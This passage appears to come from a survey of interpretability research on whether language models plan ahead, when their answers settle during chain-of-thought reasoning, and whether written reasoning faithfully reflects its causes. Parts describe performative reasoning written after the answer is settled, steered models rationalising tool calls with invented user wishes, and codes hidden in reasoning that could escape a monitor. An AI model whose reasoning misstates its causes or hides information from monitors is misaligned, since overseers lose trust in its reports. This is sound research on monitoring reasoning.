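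Steering usually worked best at the last word of the first line, where Ma and Rui's replacements also worked in most models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two studies therefore agree on Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2. Their main conclusions differ because Maar and colleagues count an effect at the last word as evidence of a planned rhyme, while Ma and Rui interpret it as the model attending to the word it has to rhyme with.

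In Gemma3 27B, too, the rhyme can come from more than the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the last word or only the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they blocked both. The same may be true of Haiku, since Lindsey's team didn't examine the last word there.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme. In their printed examples, the prompt supplies the beginning of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Maar and colleagues went further with a regeneration test. They took a couplet that the model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and let the model fill the gap. One second line, written to rhyme with "brick", began "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model adds "trick" or another "-ick" word to such lines more often than to lines written for other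 rhymes, the line was leading up to its rhyme.

All 23 models passed this test. Steered lines led up to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led up to theirs. For example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

A shared topic could also produce this result. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or the sky. If the second line stays on that topic, it is more likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. The steering direction is the average difference between two sets of lines, so it may also encode their topic. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing sets of lines in which too many ended in the same word. Running the regeneration test on near-synonyms like "fright" and "fear" would reduce it further.

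Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At the end of the first line, they weakened the transcoder features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is reasonable, since even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without interference. In these two models, the words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than they did from random sampling alone.

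However, the changed words did not make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, then let the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced this rhyme about equally often after either version. Altering the words in between is therefore not enough to show backward planning, since an intervention can change the wording without making it fit the new ending any better.

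Their analysis of the features suggests how Qwen rhymes without planning. Some features activate as the end of the second line approaches. These direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme's sound forward just before it is needed. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that also mattered mostly near the end of the line. In four examples, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Any preparation may therefore cover only the last few words.

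Qwen-3 14B shows some signs of such short-range planning. In a few of its couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote the phrase containing it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a fitting phrase like "had a recurring dream". But even in the best case, only 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had preceding words adapted to fit it.

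Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the smaller Gemma-2-2B. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well as Haiku's line. But the features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the model appears to have improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

| Study | Intervention | What counts as planning | Result for couplets |
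|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Replace the hidden state at the line break | The line takes on the other rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | Steer at the best layer and position | The line takes on the new rhyme and leads up to it when read alone | All 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Exchange rhyme features at the end of the first line | The new wording makes the new rhyme more likely than the old wording does | Little backward planning in Qwen-3 |
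| Nainani and colleagues | Subtract features for a later word | The next word and others change, and the later word disappears | None in Gemma-2-2B on one couplet |

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models doesn't explain why they found backward planning and Hanna and Ameisen found little. The regeneration test removes the first line and detects any tendency of the second line towards its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep both the first line and the steering in place, so they can detect an effect of the new wording only if it adds to an effect that is already strong. Slight preparation for the rhyme could therefore be detected by the regeneration test but missed by theirs. Their method also fails to find some rhyme features, which may weaken the intervention.

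Models can also differ in what they plan. Haiku's features stood for whole words, while most tests on open models concern only a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" rather than "light", they changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that larger models are more likely to plan specific words.

### Planning one word ahead

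Some words depend on the word that comes next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" will follow. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" already active at the word "is". Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the mistakes. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the model writes "a" by default. The "accountant" feature works largely through later features that promote "an", rather than by raising the score of "an" directly. When the researchers held all the other features constant, most of its effect disappeared.

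The model is less likely to be treating the words as a single expression in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1" than in "an accountant". Small Qwen-3 models wrote "are" here and then gave the correct number, producing "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

Maar and colleagues used a similar question to separate planning from improvisation. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and at the question mark they steered it towards the answer 1. The model then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The steering must have changed the number itself, not just the verb that agrees with it, because the model never wrote "1" when the researchers inserted "is" without steering.

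Researchers have to repeat this control for every model, because Qwen-3 14B often did write "1" when Hanna and Ameisen gave it the wrong verb "is". The effect in Gemma was much weaker on average than in this example. Steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases. It never changed the answer from 1 to 3, although it often changed the verb in those cases.

### Searching for plans in code

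In most texts, nobody knows beforehand which later word a model might plan or how far ahead. Nainani and colleagues developed a partly automated search that starts from the finished output:

1. For one token of the output, find a set of SAE features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduces about 4 million combinations of layer, feature and position to between 20,000 and 30,000.
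2. Use the logit lens to select the features that promote a token found only later in the output.
3. Subtract all the features for that later token and let the model continue. Record planning if the next token changes, at least one other token before the target changes, and the target no longer appears.
4. Record improvisation if the features affect the target only at the position just before it.

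The method gives no verdict if the target already appears in the prompt or if the altered output is nonsense.

The team applied the method to 60 short Python problems solved by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which is further trained to follow requests. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 undecided. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a single problem.

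In one problem, the model had to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. Just before the model wrote a comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second element. They interpret this to mean that the model writes the comma because it is planning to specify index 1.

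However, this feature appeared in the very first layer, at the word "sorted". The network has hardly processed the text at that point, so the feature may reflect a general association between sorting and the number 1. Subtracting unrelated features of equal strength would show how often such a change breaks the program anyway. The method would also miss a plan that affects only later words, because it requires the very next token to change.

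Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues found that this version also planned, but sometimes towards a wrong token. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign in a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign features produced the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. However, the planning problems may be harder, and the comparison favours the tuned model because the problems were selected from ones it had solved.

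### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

Training may put little pressure on language models to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model in training always receives the correct preceding words, so it gets "an" before "accountant" even if it would have written "a" itself. They suggest that models may face more pressure to plan if they have to continue from their own mistakes, as an agent does when it learns a game by trial and error.

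In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent agent that updates its hidden state several times before each move. The agent learned from rewards for solving puzzles and was given no search procedure or explicit model of the rules.

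The agent's hidden state has a separate vector for each square of the board. The team trained probes to predict from these vectors whether the agent would later push a box off a square, and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own steps. The predictions form a route on the board, so the researchers can read every stage of the plan. From the hidden state at a line break, they can read only the sound at the end of the next line.

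The agent built the route gradually over its internal updates, extending it from the boxes and the targets at the same time, much like a search in both directions. During training, the agent's ability to benefit from extra updates appeared together with these plans.

Bush and colleagues then chose a different route and added the probes' directions for it to the vectors of the relevant squares. This steered the agent onto that route, so the probes had found information that the agent uses to choose its moves.

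## Finding when the answer is settled in a chain of thought

Researchers could read a route inside the Sokoban agent before it made its first move. A language model may likewise have its answer before it writes the first word of its chain of thought, and use the text only to argue for it, or it may work out the answer as it writes. To tell which is happening, researchers try to find the model's point of commitment, after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer it would give.

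### Three ways to date commitment

In forced answering, researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence, add an end-of-reasoning marker and the first words of an answer, and record how the model completes the answer. They can also use a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states up to that sentence, or show the text so far to another language model, called a monitor, and ask which answer, if any, the text has reached.

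In this invented example, a model has to pick the least dense planet from Earth (A), Jupiter (B), Saturn (C) and Neptune (D):

| Text so far ends with | Forced answer | Probe's probability for C | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. (nothing written yet) | C | 55% | None |
| 1. I need to compare their densities. | C | 70% | None |
| 2. Earth is rocky, so it must be the densest. | C | 92% | None |
| 3. The other three are mostly gas or ice. | C | 93% | None |
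| 4. Jupiter is a gas giant, so it could be the lightest for its size. | B | 91% | None |
| 5. But its strong gravity compresses the gas. | C | 94% | None |
| 6. Saturn's density is only 0.7, less than that of water. | C | 97% | None |
| 7. So the answer is C. | C | 99% | C |

Forced answering places the commitment at sentence 5, because the answer returns to C there and stays C. A probe with a 90% threshold places it at sentence 2, and the monitor places it at sentence 7.

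Each estimate of when the answer is settled also depends on a rule the researcher chose. If an answer must last three sentences to count, the single B is ignored and forced answering places the commitment before the first sentence. Raising the probe's threshold to 95% moves its estimate to sentence 6. A monitor allowed to guess might name Saturn at any point, because its training also covered facts about planets.

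Forced answering comes closest to the definition, since it records what the model would answer. But unlike normal use, it interrupts the model, which can compute a little more while it processes the added words. A probe doesn't disturb the model but may respond to something other than the coming answer. The monitor can't detect an answer until the text reveals it, so it will usually be the last of the three to do so.

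### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS 120B. It used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

Probes that read a single token's hidden state scored near chance everywhere. The team therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and predict one of the four answer letters from the weighted hidden states. They trained these probes on texts cut off at random points so that the probes would work at any stage of the reasoning. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and told it to give no answer if the text didn't yet indicate one.

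On MMLU, probes and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the chain of thought, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a chain of thought performative if it reads like deliberation even though the model is already confident of its answer. They measure this by the difference in slope between the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the course of the text. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, so the effect was still substantial on hard questions for GPT-OSS.

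The slope difference can be near zero even when the text reveals less than the probe detects. If the probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 20% to 60%, the slope difference would be zero, although the probe was 30 points ahead throughout.

When the answer is settled also depends on the model's size. For a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain of thought. For the full DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was high almost immediately. A larger model can therefore recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out in writing.

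Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show the contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave its final answer a probability above 90% throughout. The other question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. At first the probe gave the highest probability to the option that would be right in Python 2, and this rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. At step 38 the model mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The earlier 90% therefore did not mean that the model had settled on an answer, even though the probe's confidence matched its accuracy well on average.

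The team also asked whether visible changes of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, accompany changes inside the model. In 215 of 522 MMLU texts, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These texts contained 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The team writes in the paper's summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but this is too strong, since the second rate is only a little more than twice the first.

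It was also unclear whether the probe's reading jumped before or after the model reconsidered its answer in writing. In DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought on MMLU, the model reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump as in other stretches. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the jump. The results also varied with the step window and jump size the team chose.

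A probe that detects when the answer is settled can save computation by ending the reasoning early. The paper's summary reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. The main text reports that a different pair of settings for DeepSeek-R1 saved 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. So even on hard questions, much of the reasoning text was unnecessary for most answers.

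### How often the answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, relied on forced answering alone, after every sentence. If A(i) is the answer after sentence i and n is the number of sentences, the last change comes right after sentence

t* = the largest i below n for which A(i) ≠ A(i+1)

No sentence after t* + 1 changes the answer. The answer often changed for only a single sentence, as with the B in the planet example, so the team also smoothed the sequence by accepting a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences. The table gives the smoothed results for Qwen3-4B and the accuracy the model lost when it had to answer without reasoning.

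| Task | Answer never changes | Tokens after the last change | Loss without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one tool from a list | 98.8% | 856 | Not reported |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 14.6 points |
| Write a search query | 63.0% | 107 | Not applicable |
| Give a number | 23.5% | 1,193 | 60.3 points |

Datta and colleagues summarise these results as the answer changing in only 32% of cases, with the model writing 760 more tokens after the last change. The first figure combines tasks in which the answer almost never changes with one in which it usually does. The second is close to the plain average of the four token counts. Those counts seem to cover only texts with at least one change, because when the answer never changes, 100% of the reasoning comes after it is settled, and the reported shares are much lower. If so, the 856 tokens for the choice of a tool come from about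 12 of 1,000 texts.

Smoothing can also hide late answers. If a new answer must last three sentences to count, one that first appears in the last two is missed. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, smoothing raised the share of reasoning after the last change from 16.4% to 32.9%. Both the smoothed and unsmoothed results are therefore worth reporting.

An answer can settle early and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the model was right only 5.2% of the time, but its smoothed answer never changed in 48.9% of cases. An answer may stay the same because the model had the correct one from the start, or because its reasoning isn't making progress.

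The last change of answer can be identified only after the chain of thought ends, so these token counts are an upper limit on what early stopping can save. Datta and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. On the multiple-choice questions, stopping once the probe's confidence was high enough saved Qwen3-4B about 480 tokens per question and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points. A probe trained on all four tasks together did about as well as probes trained on one task each.

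### Decisions before the first word

In that study, models committed to an answer earliest when the task was choosing a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the related decision of whether to use a tool at all. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B user requests with lists of available tools from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Depending on the request, the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or decline.

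A probe on the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

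The probe may have found the reason for a decision rather than the decision. If a user asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, the hidden state probably represents this mismatch as soon as the model has read the prompt. That would be enough to predict that the model won't call the tool, just as a capable probe can work out 21 from 4 and 17. Running each prompt several times would help distinguish the two. The hidden state before the first written word is the same in every run, so if only some runs end in a tool call, the difference must come from words the model sampled at random.

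To test whether the signal affects the decision, the team took the average hidden state before the models decided to call a tool and subtracted the average before they decided not to. They then steered the models along the resulting direction. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, with 100 cases in each condition.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
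|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 7–79%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark". Without steering, the model explained that it could only adjust the volume. With steering, it reasoned that the volume function must be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified how the reasoning had changed, and agreed on 58 of Qwen's induced tool calls on When2Call. In 53 of these, the new reasoning relied on invented facts, values or wishes of the user. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

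Esakkiraja and colleagues read this as rationalisation, meaning that the model decides first and then writes text to justify the decision. But they steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering could have distorted the reasoning sentence by sentence, and the distorted reasoning could have led to the tool call. Steering also reversed more of Qwen's decisions when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, where it reversed only 18–29%. If the text merely justified a finished decision, this difference would have no obvious explanation. Steering only up to the first written word would show how much the early state contributes.

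### Tasks where the answer comes last

The evidence for early answers comes mostly from questions that a model can often answer without reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also includes two tasks, Parity and Cycle, that models answered almost at random without a chain of thought. In Parity, the model has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. In Cycle, it gets a list of connections that form either one large ring or two small ones, and has to say whether two points are on the same ring.

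The team's method, Tele-Lens, resembles the tuned lens, but it translates a hidden state h into the final answer instead of the next word:

Tele-Lens(h) = softmax(W_U B g(A h))

A and B are trained matrices that compress the hidden state to 256 numbers and expand it again, and g is a nonlinear function between them. The team trained a separate version for each layer and applied these versions throughout the models' reasoning on 12 tasks. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model that they had trained to solve these tasks with short, decisive reasoning.

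In Parity, the probability of the right answer stayed around 50% until the smaller model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. In Cycle, the probability jumped only after the model had written out a complete path or ring. In tasks like these, the precise answer became readable one or two steps before the end.

Earlier hidden states can contain useful information even when the model reaches its final answer late. Suppose the model has to say whether the number of sevens in 7, 2, 7, 7 is odd or even. After each digit, the running result is odd, odd, even, odd. A probe for this running result should find "even" after the third digit, which is correct at that point, although the final answer is "odd".

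On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues found a rough early signal for the answer, which they attribute to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan, but the readings became stable only near the end of the chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues detected the answer earlier on MMLU, but their results aren't directly comparable because their probe could combine all the hidden states so far, whereas Tele-Lens reads one at a time.

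Zahedi and colleagues saw a similar division within one small model, Gemma-3-4B. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a lens already ranked the correct answer first somewhere in the hidden states for 89–92% of questions that needed only retrieval. For questions with several steps, the share was 39–63%, and wrong answers of the same kind ranked first in at most 5% of cases. The exception was ordering puzzles, which the model solved only as it wrote its last steps.

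Daniel Scalena and colleagues (2026) also describe an abrupt transition. According to Han and colleagues, they estimated how much each reasoning step influences the probabilities of the answers, and found a sharp commitment boundary that can also be decoded from the hidden states. This is compatible with the gradual curves that Boppana and colleagues report for GPQA, because those curves are averages. If ten texts each jump from 25% to 100% at a different tenth of their length, the average rises in a nearly straight line. Testing whether commitment is sudden therefore requires looking at individual texts.

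### The final answer or the next word?

A chain of thought often includes several candidate answers before the final one is settled. If the model is about to write "Jupiter" and Jupiter is also the final answer, a probe may predict that answer correctly by detecting the next word, even if the answer isn't settled yet.

To distinguish the model's final answer from the candidate it was about to mention, Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same design, one to predict each. They used puzzles in which the model follows rules to find the right candidate among several. Each candidate appears once and in the same role, so surface features of the puzzle don't reveal the answer. They trained both probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one.

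The chance levels differ slightly. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time, which averages 0.186 over the puzzles. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that only learned to exclude the right one would succeed 1/(K−1) of the time, or 0.234. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention scored 0.966 and the one for the final answer 0.221. The difference between their gains over chance is

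(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was about 0.58. In Qwen3.5-4B, it appeared at every layer tested from layer 20 on, so it isn't limited to the last layer, which produces the next word.

The probe could detect the final answer only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe scored 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer word, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. The score fell back to 0.389 two tokens after the word. Anyone who measured only at the peak could mistake the model's preparation to write the word for a decision about the answer.

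The low scores at earlier positions are less surprising. Llama 3.1 8B scored no better than chance on these puzzles without reasoning, so it couldn't have computed the answer at the start. The new finding is that a probe can recover a candidate almost perfectly just before the model rejects it.

The result doesn't hold in every setting. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with an attention probe that read the whole text so far. They could decode both the final answer and the next option the model mentioned, but the final answer was easier to decode. At one of the two layers they examined, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, and the probe for the next mention did so by 23.0. Even at positions before the model had referred to any option by letter, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points.

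When the model's answer was wrong, the probe still usually predicted that answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer in 79.8% of cases and the correct answer in 11.5%. The probe therefore can't have succeeded just by solving the questions itself.

The 62.8 and 23.0 points don't measure how much information the hidden states hold about each target, because the next mention is harder to predict than the final answer. The next mention keeps changing within a text, while the final answer stays the same. Even someone who knew each text's most frequent letter and always guessed it would get the next mention right only 57.7% of the time.

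Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably on the puzzles. They also failed to find early answers in a 7-billion-weight relative of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through its reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a probe scored 29.4%, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. But this probe read only 64 tokens at a time, so the test was weaker than Boppana and colleagues' original.

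The team's causal tests didn't settle the matter either. In the first, the team steered hidden states towards a different candidate. As a check, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where the method should work most easily, but the answer didn't change in any of the 400 cases. They therefore drew no conclusion from the steering.

In the other test, the team swapped hidden states between two mentions, which usually made the model name a different candidate next. The swap changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. This suggests that the model's conclusion doesn't depend on which candidate it names along the way. But the team ran this test after the first had failed, and hadn't decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect. None of their experiments identifies a hidden state that holds the decision.

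### Moving a hidden state out of the chain of thought

Patching can also reveal what the hidden states contain. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave a model each school mathematics problem twice, once asking it to reason step by step and once asking for only the answer. They copied the hidden state at one token of the reasoning to the end of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue from there.

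| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct without reasoning | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one copied state leads to the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems the models got wrong when they used written reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

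As with back-patching, a problem counts as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds. The team tried every token of the reasoning in half of the layers, which means about 2,900 attempts for a 180-token text in Llama, which has 32 layers. They tested random vectors of the same length in the places where a copied state had worked, and 20.7% of these also produced the correct answer. With thousands of attempts per problem, random vectors might also solve a large share of the problems.

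A random vector may help with arithmetic by disrupting the request for a bare answer, so that the model starts to reason in writing. Copied states often had this effect, and the pattern of successes fits this explanation. With Llama, states from verbs worked in 41.8% of attempts, but states from the results of calculations worked in only 19.2%. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked in 33.6% of attempts, and those from the last quarter in 22.0%. If the copied states carried the answer, one would expect the opposite, since the model comes closer to the answer as it writes. The experiment shows that a copied state can trigger a successful solution, but not that the state contains the solution.

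In a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, labelled each state by whether copying it led to the correct answer. Probes could tell successful from unsuccessful states on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. For each question, the researchers then averaged the successful states (c₊) and the unsuccessful ones (c₋) and combined them into a direction:

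d = c₊ − 0.5 c₋

Before the model answered, the researchers rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point along the direction d, keeping its length the same. Without a request for reasoning, average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it was 69% for Llama and 77% for Qwen. The altered models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as with full reasoning.

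These figures don't mean that the models knew 85% of the answers in advance, because the researchers needed the complete reasoning and the correct answer to each question to select the successful states and build its direction. When a question has only two or three possible answers, this selection can give the model the solution. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions of a task, the gain disappeared, with accuracies of 46% and 50%. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest training a model to predict the right direction from the prompt alone. If that worked on new questions, it would be much better evidence that the written reasoning is unnecessary.

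### What an early answer leaves open

The best predictor of when a model commits to an answer is whether it can get the answer in one forward pass. Models, especially large ones, tend to commit early on recall questions, tool choices and familiar multiple-choice questions. They tend to commit later on calculations, counting and ordering puzzles, where each step needs the result of the one before. This is partly because of arithmetic, since if reasoning raises accuracy by 60 percentage points, the answer must change in at least 60% of cases.

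Easy questions are more informative than hard ones, because the model keeps writing even though its answer is already right. But the model may still have been open to changing an answer that never changed. Suppose its first guess is right on 90 of 100 questions, and its reasoning finds and corrects the 10 mistakes. Forcing the model to answer at the start would then produce its final answer in 90 cases, which would suggest that it had already committed to those answers and didn't need the reasoning. Yet the model checked all 100 answers in the same way, and without the check it would have made 10 more mistakes. Whether it had committed to those 90 answers depends on whether it would have changed them if the check had found a problem.

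To find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning, for example by inserting an error into one step, and see whether the answer changes to match. A probe can't show this because it is applied only to the reasoning the model actually wrote.

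## Testing whether the written steps affect the answer and disclose its causes

When researchers alter a chain of thought and the answer changes with it, they learn that the model uses the text, but not whether the text names what led to the answer. For example, if a remark in the prompt has changed the answer, the chain of thought may strongly influence that answer without mentioning the remark. A chain of thought serves as both part of the computation and an explanation of it, so researchers need one test for whether the answer depends on the text and another for whether the text discloses the answer's causes.

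### Five ways to alter the text

Suppose a model writes "4 + 17 = 21, and twice that is" and then answers 42. A researcher can replace this text in five ways and ask for the answer again:

| Test | Altered text | Answer if the model relies on the text | What an answer of 42 leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | (nothing) | Wrong or less certain | The model may still use the text to check its answer |
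| Inserted error | 4 + 17 = 22, and twice that is | 44 | The model may have corrected the error |
| Paraphrase | Adding 17 to 4 gives 21, which doubles to | 42, unless the exact wording matters | A private code in the numbers would survive |
| Filler | … … … | Wrong or less certain | The model may compute the answer while it processes the dots |
| Swap | 6 + 9 = 15, and three times that is | 45 | The model may ignore text that doesn't fit the question |

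In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first four tests on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged only four sentences. For truncation, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the reasoning they kept. They measured the area above this curve, which is 0 if no cut changes an answer. For inserted errors, they did the same using the error's position in the reasoning.

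| Questions | Truncation | Inserted error | Accuracy without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% / 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% / 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% / 66% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% / 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% / 96% |

The logic questions show that written reasoning can affect answers without making them much more accurate. The reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

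Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less certain but still gives the same answer. *LIFT* (2025) therefore measures truncation by the drop in log-probability:

s(i) = log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_(i−1))

Here a is the answer, q the question and r₁ to r_n the reasoning steps. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with all the steps and 0.3 without step 4 and the steps after it, s(4) is ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The score measures the combined effect of all the removed steps, so it doesn't show that step 4 itself matters.

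Lanham and colleagues inserted errors by having another language model write a mistaken version of one sentence of the reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a group own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the group own at least four. The altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%. The model then reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer.

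When an error inserted into a model's written steps doesn't change its final answer, the steps that follow can show whether the model corrected the error openly. If it writes "wait, 4 + 17 is 21", it has done so, and its answer may well depend on the correction. If it writes "4 + 17 = 22, and twice that is 42", the text no longer supports the answer, since twice 22 is 44. Counting only final answers would not distinguish these cases. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found both faithful and unfaithful recoveries from errors, and evidence that different mechanisms produce them.

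Paraphrasing the written steps made almost no difference to accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. The model that reworded the steps never saw the question, so it couldn't add the answer itself. This is good evidence against a code in punctuation or word choice. It doesn't rule out the code in Levy and colleagues' whiteboard example, where every number is too high by ten, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the wrong numbers.

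Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-weight model's answer less often than it changed a 13-billion-weight model's. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

### Filler and invisible reasoning

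When Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, it was no more accurate than when it answered immediately. They concluded that the extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues showed that filler such as dots can help a transformer, but only on tasks whose parts it can compute in parallel and only after training with filler.

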